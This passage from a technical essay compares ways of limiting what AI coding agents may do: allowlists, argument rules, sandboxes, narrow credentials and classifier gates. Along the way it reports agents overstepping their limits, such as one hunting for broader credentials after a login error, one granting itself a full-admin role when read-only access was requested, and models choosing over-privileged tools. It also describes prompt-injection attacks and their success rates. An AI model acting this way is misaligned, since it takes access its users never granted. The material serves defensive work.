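Ranum expected executives to object that nobody could know every application on a complicated network, and replied that a technology chief without even a vague idea of what the network does can't plan for capacity or disasters either. The security writer Daniel Miessler responded on behalf of administrators, arguing that they maintain systems others wrote and barely have the power to get patches installed, let alone rethink the whole design. Miessler likes the principle but thinks it belongs in future products.

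In a November 2005 column for IT Architect, Gary McGraw agreed with Ranum but said success depends on a solid understanding of what people need to do their jobs. He gave the examples of bank tellers, who may carry out only a small set of transactions, and receptionists, whose job descriptions list their duties rather than everything they must not do. Both jobs are fairly predictable. An agent that reconciles invoices every Friday resembles the teller, and somebody could list its tools in an afternoon. A coding agent may need a different program for each bug, and nobody knows which one until the agent has looked at the bug.

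Even a good list interrupts long tasks. Suppose an allowlist covers 98% of the commands an agent will want, and a task takes 40 commands. If the gaps are spread evenly, the chance of finishing without a refusal is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

so more than half of such tasks hit at least one refusal. Some of those the agent can work around. The others wait for someone to add a rule, and a person who has done that several times in a day will be tempted to write a broad one.

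Harness makers are in the position Miessler had in mind, because they design the product and can choose its default. Claude Code has a mode called dontAsk that is close to default-deny, but interactive sessions don't start in it.

### Three new tools

Suppose a customer-database server offers `get_contact`, `update_contact` and `delete_contact`. The sales team wants its agent to look up and correct contacts, but never to remove them or send them to outsiders. After the team writes its policy, the server's provider adds three tools. `list_birthdays` is harmless, `merge_contacts` removes one of two records, and `share_list` sends contacts to an outside address.

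| Policy | `list_birthdays` | `merge_contacts` | `share_list` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: deny `delete_contact`, run everything else | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Allowlist: allow `get_contact` and `update_contact`, refuse everything else | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Allowlist with a wildcard: allow every tool of this server | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ask default: allow the same two tools, deny `delete_contact`, ask about the rest | Waits for a person | Waits for a person | Waits for a person |

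The blocklist permits two things the team wanted to prevent, even though nobody made a mistake when writing it. The exact allowlist prevents both, but it also blocks the birthday list until someone adds it. The wildcard removes that advantage because it approves tools that didn't exist when the team wrote the rule.

Three new tools is a realistic number, since the updates that *SchemaCaps* examined added about four each on average.

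With the ask default, a person can approve the birthday list and refuse the other two, but that person has to recognize the danger. If the user has asked the agent to clean up duplicate contacts, a request to run `merge_contacts` looks like part of the job.

### What happens when a person has to decide

Anthropic's article on how it built Claude Code's auto mode reports that 93% of prompts end in approval, but doesn't give the number of users, the period or the counting method. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%, also without giving a sample or method.

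A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests they read some dialogs more closely than others, although they presumably reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. The table is calculated from the published totals.

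| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repeated prompts seem to tire people, so they may pay less attention to each one under a policy that prompts more often.

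Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its own product. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did better with an ordinary prompt, but they saw unsafe requests far more often. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones, which is closer to normal work.

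If the sales team's reviewer caught calls at the testers' average rate, and each decision were independent, the chance of stopping both harmful tools would be 0.136², or about 2%. The real chance could be higher, because a new tool name may stand out more than another shell command.

Anthropic has responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. It introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in August began making it the default on most individual and team plans.

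### How an allowlist widens

Users can also add to the list by answering a permission prompt. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing it allows every command that begins with `npm test`, including in later sessions anywhere in the repository. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward any plan that, like this one, saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier check.

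Users also write broad rules on purpose. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell by hand. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python's, which is almost the same thing. If these two figures are shares of all active users, nearly every handwritten allowlist is close to unlimited. If they are shares of only those who wrote a rule, about half are. Anthropic's wording leaves this unclear. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, where the allowlist hardly matters.

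An allowlist can approve more than its author intended when it includes programs that start other programs. For example, developers use `devbox run` to run a command inside a prepared environment, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` approves any command that follows. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. For another group of programs that start others, Claude Code ignores allow rules that end in a wildcard and still asks for approval in Manual mode.

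An allowlist that people can widen freely needs its own blocklist. Auto mode suspends the worst of these broad rules until the user changes mode. It relies on the built-in list in which Chen and Lin found a gap, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

### Why a broad wildcard works only in a deny rule

Claude Code accepts `mcp__*` in the deny list, where the pattern blocks the tools of every outside server, but skips it in the allow list. An allow rule can use a wildcard in a tool's name only after the full name of one server, as in `mcp__crm__*`, so that the rule refers to a server the user has configured.

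The difference follows from the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a user denies `mcp__*` and later installs a useful server, its tools don't work until the user changes the rule. If `mcp__*` worked as an allow rule, every tool of every server installed later would run without a prompt, no matter who wrote the server.

Claude Code treats the two lists differently in other ways too:

| What the rule contains | In the deny list | In the allow list |
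|---|---|---|
| The value of one argument, as in `Agent(model:opus)` | Blocks calls with that value | Not available |
| A file path, when the agent uses a link to the file | Applies if the link or the file matches | Applies only if both match |
| A folder name, as in `Read(secrets/**)` | Covers folders of that name at any depth | Covers only the one in the current folder |

One bad property is enough to make a call harmful, but no single good property makes it safe. If $b_i$ is true when the *i*-th property of a call is dangerous, then

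$$\text{harmful} = b_1 \lor b_2 \lor \dots \lor b_k$$

Finding one condition that makes a call unsafe is enough to justify denying it, but allowing it requires ruling out every such condition. Anthropic gives this reason for the first row of the table, saying that one argument's value wouldn't establish that a call is safe overall.

These precautions have two large gaps. A rule such as `mcp__crm__*` still approves every tool the provider adds to that server, including `merge_contacts` and `share_list`. The broadest permission needs no wildcard, because the allow rule `Bash` on its own covers every shell command.

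### Cursor replaces its blocklist

The code editor Cursor lets its agent run some commands automatically. In July 2025, version 1.3 switched this feature from a blocklist to an allowlist, according to Venom's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. Someone replying to positron in the Cursor forum thread *Executes commands without permission* also said that the company was retiring the blocklist.

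NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that in Cursor versions before 1.3, an attacker could run commands outside the allowlist without the user's approval. NVD published the entry on August 1, a few days after the release that fixed the flaw. Cursor already had an allowlist in those versions, so the switch didn't introduce the problem. The flaw shows that a harness designed to block unlisted commands can still run one if it parses the command text incorrectly.

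By June 2026, Cursor's documentation described its allowlists as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). The allowlist had become one of three modes, and Auto-review was the default. Like Anthropic, Cursor now uses a classifier to decide whether many tool calls can run, and it describes that classifier as best-effort too.

### Hiding tools and telling the model not to use them

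A team could also put its allowlist in the prompt and instruct the model to use nothing else. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared this with hiding the other tools from the model.

Uppala built a catalogue of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks designed to lead a model to choose a forbidden tool. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the chief financial officer and demands an urgent refund, which requires a payments tool. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from at a time. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

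| Model | No guidance | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros were guaranteed, since a model can't select a tool that isn't among its options. The middle column depends on the models, which were small or mid-sized, and on the test's requirement that they call a tool every time, which left them no way to decline.

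In a second test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let them call no tool. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, but Llama did so in only 13%. Being forced to choose a tool may therefore explain much of Haiku's 11.5% in the first test.

Hiding the forbidden tools raised Llama's figure to 29%. In the other 71% of cases, it called a permitted tool that couldn't do what the user had asked. Hiding the right tool from a model may therefore not stop it from calling another one.

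The effect on ordinary work varied by model. When Uppala replaced the instruction with hiding tools, success on 140 permitted requests rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama and fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen. Success barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, which completed less than a fifth of the requests either way. The gate refused none of the permitted calls, so the differences come from how each model chose from a shorter list of tools.

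Uppala's gate allows tools by label instead of listing them individually. Each tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent's role determines which labels it may see. The gate is default-deny because it never offers an agent a tool without a suitable label. But a new tool labelled "payments" automatically becomes available to every payments agent, as it would under a wildcard, so somebody has to review the labels. The gate also checks each call when the model makes it, in case the model names a tool it was never shown.

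### Entries the agent does not need

Allowlists often contain a powerful tool that someone added in case the agent needed it. This is risky because many agents don't always choose the narrowest tool for the job.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow powers and three with broad ones, and any of them could complete it. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that can also open emails and files. The narrow tools had temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had up to five turns. It failed if it used a broad tool while a narrow one remained untried.

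Six models failed in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, failed in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Most of GPT-5.2's failures followed an error. It chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This standard for failure is strict, because a person whose first two tools had failed might reasonably try a different kind. Still, the agent repeatedly chose more powerful tools when a lack of power hadn't caused the error. A refusal from a permission gate might have the same effect, though the test used only temporary errors.

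Instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced the failures, but were less effective after errors. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help either. One method cut a Qwen model's harmful-behavior score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's failures from 64.9% to 27% of tasks. Because that failure rate is still high, removing the broad tool from the allowlist is safer if the agent can do without it.

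### Testing whether a permission is necessary

To test whether an agent needs a permission, one can remove it and rerun the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this for the instruction files that many repositories contain, such as `AGENTS.md`. An attacker can plant a request in such a file, such as uploading part of the project before finishing the task.

Aletheia uses a language model to translate the file's requests into separate permissions. It runs the agent once with all of them, then once more for each permission with only that one removed. Every run starts from the same copy of the project and ends with the same tests of the resulting code. With *A*(*C*) as the access that a set of permissions *C* allows, permission *p* is unnecessary for the task if

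$$\text{Pass}(C) \ \wedge\ \text{Pass}(C \setminus \{p\}) \ \wedge\ A(C \setminus \{p\}) \subsetneq A(C)$$

The last condition deals with overlap. If one permission covers a file and another covers its whole folder, removing the first changes nothing, so a passing test wouldn't show that the agent could do without the file.

Aletheia flags a file if at least one of its permissions is unnecessary. It flagged all 314 attack files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. Every test used the same small task, renaming one function in a Python program. That requires very little extra access, so the attacks stood out. A larger task that legitimately uses the network would be a harder test.

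The same method could trim an agent's allowlist. A team would check which permissions the agent can do without on a set of typical tasks. Testing ten permissions separately takes 11 runs per task, while testing every combination would take 1,024. A successful run shows that the agent can complete that task without the permission, although a different task may need it. A failed run is much weaker evidence that the permission is necessary, because the agent may have failed for an unrelated reason.

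Testing each entry separately can also mislead a team that then removes every entry that looked unnecessary. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can each do the whole job. Each looks unnecessary while the other is available, but an agent with neither may be unable to finish. A team can avoid this by removing one entry at a time, keeping it out if the tasks still pass, and testing the next entry against the shorter list.

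## What can enforce a restriction that a name rule cannot

Suppose a project keeps the keys to its payment service in a folder called `secrets`, and the team forbids the agent to read the folder or send its contents out. Tool names alone can't express this restriction. Blocking the file-reading tool would also keep the agent from reading the code it has to fix, and if the team blocked only particular commands, the agent could still open the files with others.

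Reading and sending files need separate protection, because a program can upload a file that the model has never read. But when a hosted model reads a file, the harness sends the contents to the company that runs the model, and Anthropic notes that isolating the agent doesn't change this.

The team can enforce the restriction in the harness, in the operating system, at the service the keys give access to, or through a second model that reviews each call.

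### Rules on the arguments of a call

A harness that checks arguments can allow the file-reading tool and still refuse one folder. Claude Code's path rules do this for its own file tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a general language for such rules, which works with any tool that takes structured arguments. A rule has an effect (`allow` or `forbid`), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for refused calls. In a notation close to theirs, the team could write:

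```text
forbid read_file  when { path match "^secrets/" }
                  fallback return "The secrets folder is off limits."
allow  read_file  when { path match ".*" }
allow  send_email when { to == "auditor@example.com" }
```

The word `match` introduces a regular expression. Conditions can also compare numbers, look for a value in a list, and combine with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback can end the run, ask the user or, as here, return a message so the agent can try something else. Progent checks `forbid` rules before `allow` rules and refuses any call that no rule matches.

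| Call | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read `src/payment.py` | Runs | An `allow` rule matches |
| Read `secrets/live.key` | Stops | The `forbid` rule matches |
| Email a stranger | Stops | No rule matches |
| Email the auditor a message that contains a key | Runs | The rule checks only the recipient |
| Run a shell command | Stops | No rule matches |

If the team adds an `allow` rule for the shell, its conditions have to match command text again, because the argument is a whole command. A path is also a kind of name. In an example from UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, the path `/repo/exports/latest` appears to be inside the permitted folder but leads through a link to `/private/payroll`. The harness therefore has to resolve a path to its real location before checking it against a rule.

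The email to the auditor gets through because the rule doesn't check where the text came from. Labels that follow the data can help with that. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to argument rules by recording whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. A rule could then accept a recipient's address that the user typed but reject one that the agent found in a stranger's email. Fixed rules make the decision, but a language model fills in some of the records they use, so a mistake by the model can still lead to the wrong decision.

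Writing conditions by hand for every tool and task would take a lot of work. Progent uses a model to write a policy from the user's request and propose updates as the agent gathers more information. After each tool call, the model first checks whether the policy might need an update, without access to the call's result, which could contain planted instructions. If an update might be needed, the model then processes the result and proposes a new policy.

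A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. With *A*(*P*) as the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P′* automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent can narrow an agent's permissions without asking, but any other update needs approval. For example, once the agent has learned the user's Slack name, Progent can limit messages to that recipient automatically. If a planted instruction fooled the model into trying to forward the inbox, the agent would need a new permission, and Progent's solver would flag that update. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

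The team could put its `forbid` rule in a separate generic policy, which a task's own policy can't override. (The paper also states that the combined policies never allow more than the generic one. The published algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because a task's policy can allow calls that the generic policy leaves undecided.)

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o, and every policy update was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they saw, so an ordinary reviewer might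 do worse.

Shi and colleagues say Progent maintained task completion on both benchmarks, but they give the rates only in charts. In the AgentDojo charts, Progent stopped more attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than a filter that allows or hides whole tools. This comparison is the most relevant to name rules because the filter ignores arguments.

These results are better evidence about controlling what an agent sends than what it reads. In the AgentDojo test, a generic policy let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the test hardly measured whether Progent can keep an agent out of a folder. Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Binding each rule to a known provider might have stopped some of them.

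### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox enforces its restrictions when a process opens a file or a network connection, so they apply whichever program the agent ran and however it wrote the command. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. It is off by default, and it works on macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux, but not natively on Windows.

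Sandboxed commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But by default they can read the entire computer except for certain denied folders, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* as of May 2026. Turning on the sandbox therefore doesn't stop commands from reading the `secrets` folder unless the team also adds it to the denied folders.

Claude Code can take that name from the permission rules. When it builds the sandbox, it merges the paths and domains in those rules with the sandbox's own settings. A team could write:

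```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./secrets/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Claude Code now enforces the deny rule in two places. The harness checks calls to its file tools and shell commands it recognizes against the rule, and the operating system blocks every sandboxed process from reading the folder.

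| How the agent tries to read the folder | Does the deny rule alone stop it? | Does the rule stop it with the sandbox on? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's `Read` tool | Yes | Yes |
| A shell command that Claude Code recognizes and that names the file | Yes | Yes |
| A program that opens the file itself | No | Yes |
| A tool from an MCP server on the same machine | No | No |

The merge works in only one direction. According to Anthropic, listing a path under the sandbox's `denyRead` setting doesn't stop the `Read` tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit `WebFetch`. The team should therefore write the restriction as a permission rule. Copying a path between the sandbox settings and a `Read` rule can also change its meaning, because a single leading slash means the root of the disk in the settings but not in the rule.

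Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks or several kinds of helper program. The built-in tools still follow permission rules, but local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. When Claude opens apps and controls the screen, it also acts outside the sandbox.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. A user can exempt commands that don't work in it, and Claude can ask to retry a failed command without it. In Manual mode, the retry normally prompts the user, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A broad allow rule that someone wrote to avoid prompts can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns these retries off. The other setting in the example, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of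 running commands without it.

The network half of the sandbox sends connections through a proxy that checks the destination against a list of allowed domains. This matters even if the agent can't read the folder, because a copy of a key may also be in a log or an environment variable. Claude Code has a separate setting that removes environment variables the user lists before a sandboxed command runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both halves, because without network limits an agent could send out the files it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

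As of May 2026, the built-in proxy checked only the hostname and didn't decrypt traffic, so it couldn't detect a key being sent over a connection. If the allowlist includes `github.com`, an agent may be able to upload the key to somebody else's repository there. For teams that need more protection, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

Allow rules can also widen the sandbox's network limits. A rule such as `WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)` lets the agent read pages on that domain, but it also adds the domain to the sandbox's list of allowed domains. Shell commands can then connect to the site and possibly upload data to it. A bare `WebFetch` rule lets Claude fetch any page without adding to the list.

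A team can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that the limits also apply to file tools, local MCP servers and hooks. Leaving the folder out of the container is probably the most reliable way to protect it, since nothing inside the container can then open it. If the folder is inside and the container has network access, the agent may still leak what it can read.

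The main drawback of a sandbox is the setup. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. Docker, for example, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and for approvals. Its network access is off by default, so software installations fail until the user turns it on. A sandbox can also save the user work. Claude Code, for example, runs most sandboxed commands without asking for approval.

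### Credentials that lack the right

A service can refuse any operation that the agent's credential doesn't permit, whatever the agent's tool is called. Suppose the sales team gives its agent a key that can read and update contacts but not delete them. If the contacts database treats a merge as a deletion, it refuses `merge_contacts` even though nobody has written a rule for that tool.

Claude Code's cloud sessions use this method for GitHub. The agent works in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. According to Anthropic, the agent gets a separate credential with limited access to the repository, while a proxy outside the machine holds the user's GitHub token and checks that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. A steered agent can still use the repository within those limits, but it can't read the user's token or send it to anyone.

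The same arrangement would work for the keys in the `secrets` folder. If the agent needs to test the payment code, the team could keep the real keys in a proxy and remove the folder from the agent's machine. A simpler option is to give the agent a test key that can't move real money. The agent might still leak that key, but this would do much less harm.

A narrow credential doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one, as an agent in Anthropic's log tried to do after a login error. The agent must also be unable to grant itself more rights. In another case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught this, but a credential that couldn't assign such roles would also have prevented it.

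The service also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. If the agent may read customer records and send email, both services will accept its requests even when the email contains a confidential record. A team can also restrict only what the service lets it restrict. If a service offers only a single key that grants full access, the team needs a proxy to check requests.

Somebody has to issue these credentials, replace them when they expire, and maintain a proxy for each service that needs one. Anthropic does this for sessions on its own machines, but an organization that hosts its own sessions has to manage the git credentials too.

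### Models that judge what a call would do

A second model can read a proposed call and estimate its effect, even if the command isn't on any list. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested how well models do this when given explicit policy questions. Most of the models were decision models, which read a description of a situation and return a probability for each question without generating text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells this kind of gate.

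The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls from a range of development scenarios. The main results cover 23 rules that describe harmful actions, such as reading credentials, permanently deleting data or sending data to an outside host. The held-out test set included 95 calls that read credentials and 330 that sent data out, so both parts of the team's restriction were well represented.

Each model first received a one-sentence definition of every rule, then the same definitions with examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. The table shows results for five models, with the definitions-only result first.

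| Model | Harmful properties detected | Harmless calls interrupted | Harmful calls missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% → 98.2% | 30.6% → 4.8% | 3.1% → 1.3% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% → 98.6% | 11.5% → 6.3% | 4.3% → 0.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% → 98.5% | 21.8% → 11.5% | 6.6% → 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% → 92.5% | 11.9% → 16.3% | 10.0% → 1.3% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% → 80.1% | 12.3% → 11.1% | 23.8% → 6.4% |

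Examples improved detection by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points in all 23 models that completed the comparison. They also reduced the false alarm rate per rule in 21 of those models. Jev's false alarm rate per rule fell from 2.49% to 0.83%.

A rate of 2.49% sounds low, but the gate checks every call against 23 rules. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless call would be

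$$1 - (1 - 0.0249)^{23} \approx 0.44$$

Jev interrupted 30.6% of harmless calls, probably because several rules tended to misfire on the same call. The share of harmless calls interrupted is therefore a more useful measure for comparing such gates than the error rate per rule, which can be low even when a gate interrupts many harmless calls.

Beno also tested whether the models were just matching names. When generic descriptions replaced the names of commands, tools and services in the examples, detection by the ten strongest models changed by half a point at most. Six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The strong models could apparently already recognize what the commands do and used the examples mainly to determine each rule's limits.

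The results may not carry over to real work. Models wrote and labeled the calls, and the study had only 252 harmless calls for measuring interruptions. On 16 new scenarios, Jev detected 95.6% of the harmful properties and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless calls. The study didn't test the models against an attacker who tries to mislead them.

A model can also classify a call only from the input it receives. In the main test, that input included the call and some details of the environment, but not the user's request or the project's files. If a call runs a script that opens the `secrets` folder but doesn't include the script's text, the model has no evidence that the script is dangerous. Even when a call contains the evidence, it may be too long to give the model in full. When Beno cut long calls to their first 16 KiB, detection fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models, although only 20 calls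 were long enough to be cut.

Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier more context. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where an attacker could have planted text to mislead it. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Calls | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
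| Real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

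This probably explains much of the difference from Beno's results. Beno asked whether a call has a certain property, while auto mode also has to decide whether the user wanted the action. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission in an outside test, which concentrated on cases where that permission was in doubt. The team's restriction is easier to judge because it applies whatever the user says.

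Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and reported in August 2026 that it is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also checks whether the destination of a git push is public, private or trusted. Its miss rate on attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response to them.

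Anthropic also commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models in bypassPermissions mode, where no classifier reviews the calls. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Automatic review appears to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, unless other differences between the two modes contributed.

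As of March 2026, file reads skipped auto mode's classifier because they don't change anything, so the classifier wouldn't stop an agent from reading the `secrets` folder. It might stop a later upload, but by then the contents would already have gone to the model's provider. A `Read` deny rule blocks these reads for the built-in tools, because Claude Code checks deny rules first.

Judging models are fairly fast and cheap. Jev took a median of 120 milliseconds per call and cost $0.46 per thousand calls. When Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way and continues. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user.

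### Jobs that name rules still do well

A name rule works well for a tool the agent never needs. Local MCP servers run outside Claude Code's sandbox, so a server that can read the disk could open the `secrets` folder. If the project doesn't need that server, one deny rule on its name removes all its tools from the model's view.

Deny rules on commands help prevent ordinary mistakes, including some that a sandbox permits. A sandboxed command can write to the working directory, so it can also delete a week of unsaved work there. A rule against the usual deletion command would catch many such accidents. The instructor of the UT Austin lecture allows every shell command except those blocked by about 20 deny rules, which are meant to catch what the slides call "classic disasters". The instructor also keeps important work in a remote repository, reviews the agent's changes, and warns students not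 to start with these settings.

Ask rules can pick out the few calls that a person should see. For example, the sandbox may allow the host and the agent's credential may permit the push, but an ask rule for `git push` still brings up a prompt, even in auto mode and even when the command runs in the sandbox. Reviewing a few important requests instead of dozens of routine ones should help people catch dangerous commands, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer of them as the prompts added up.

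People can also read and compare rule files, keep them in version control, review changes, and see who added a rule and when. A new colleague who finds `Read(./secrets/**)` in the deny list can see which folder is off limits, and anyone who moves the keys can find the line to change. With the same harness, settings and mode, the rules also give the same call the same verdict every time. Hosted models are less stable. When Beno sent identical requests two weeks apart, detection by two of the models changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points.
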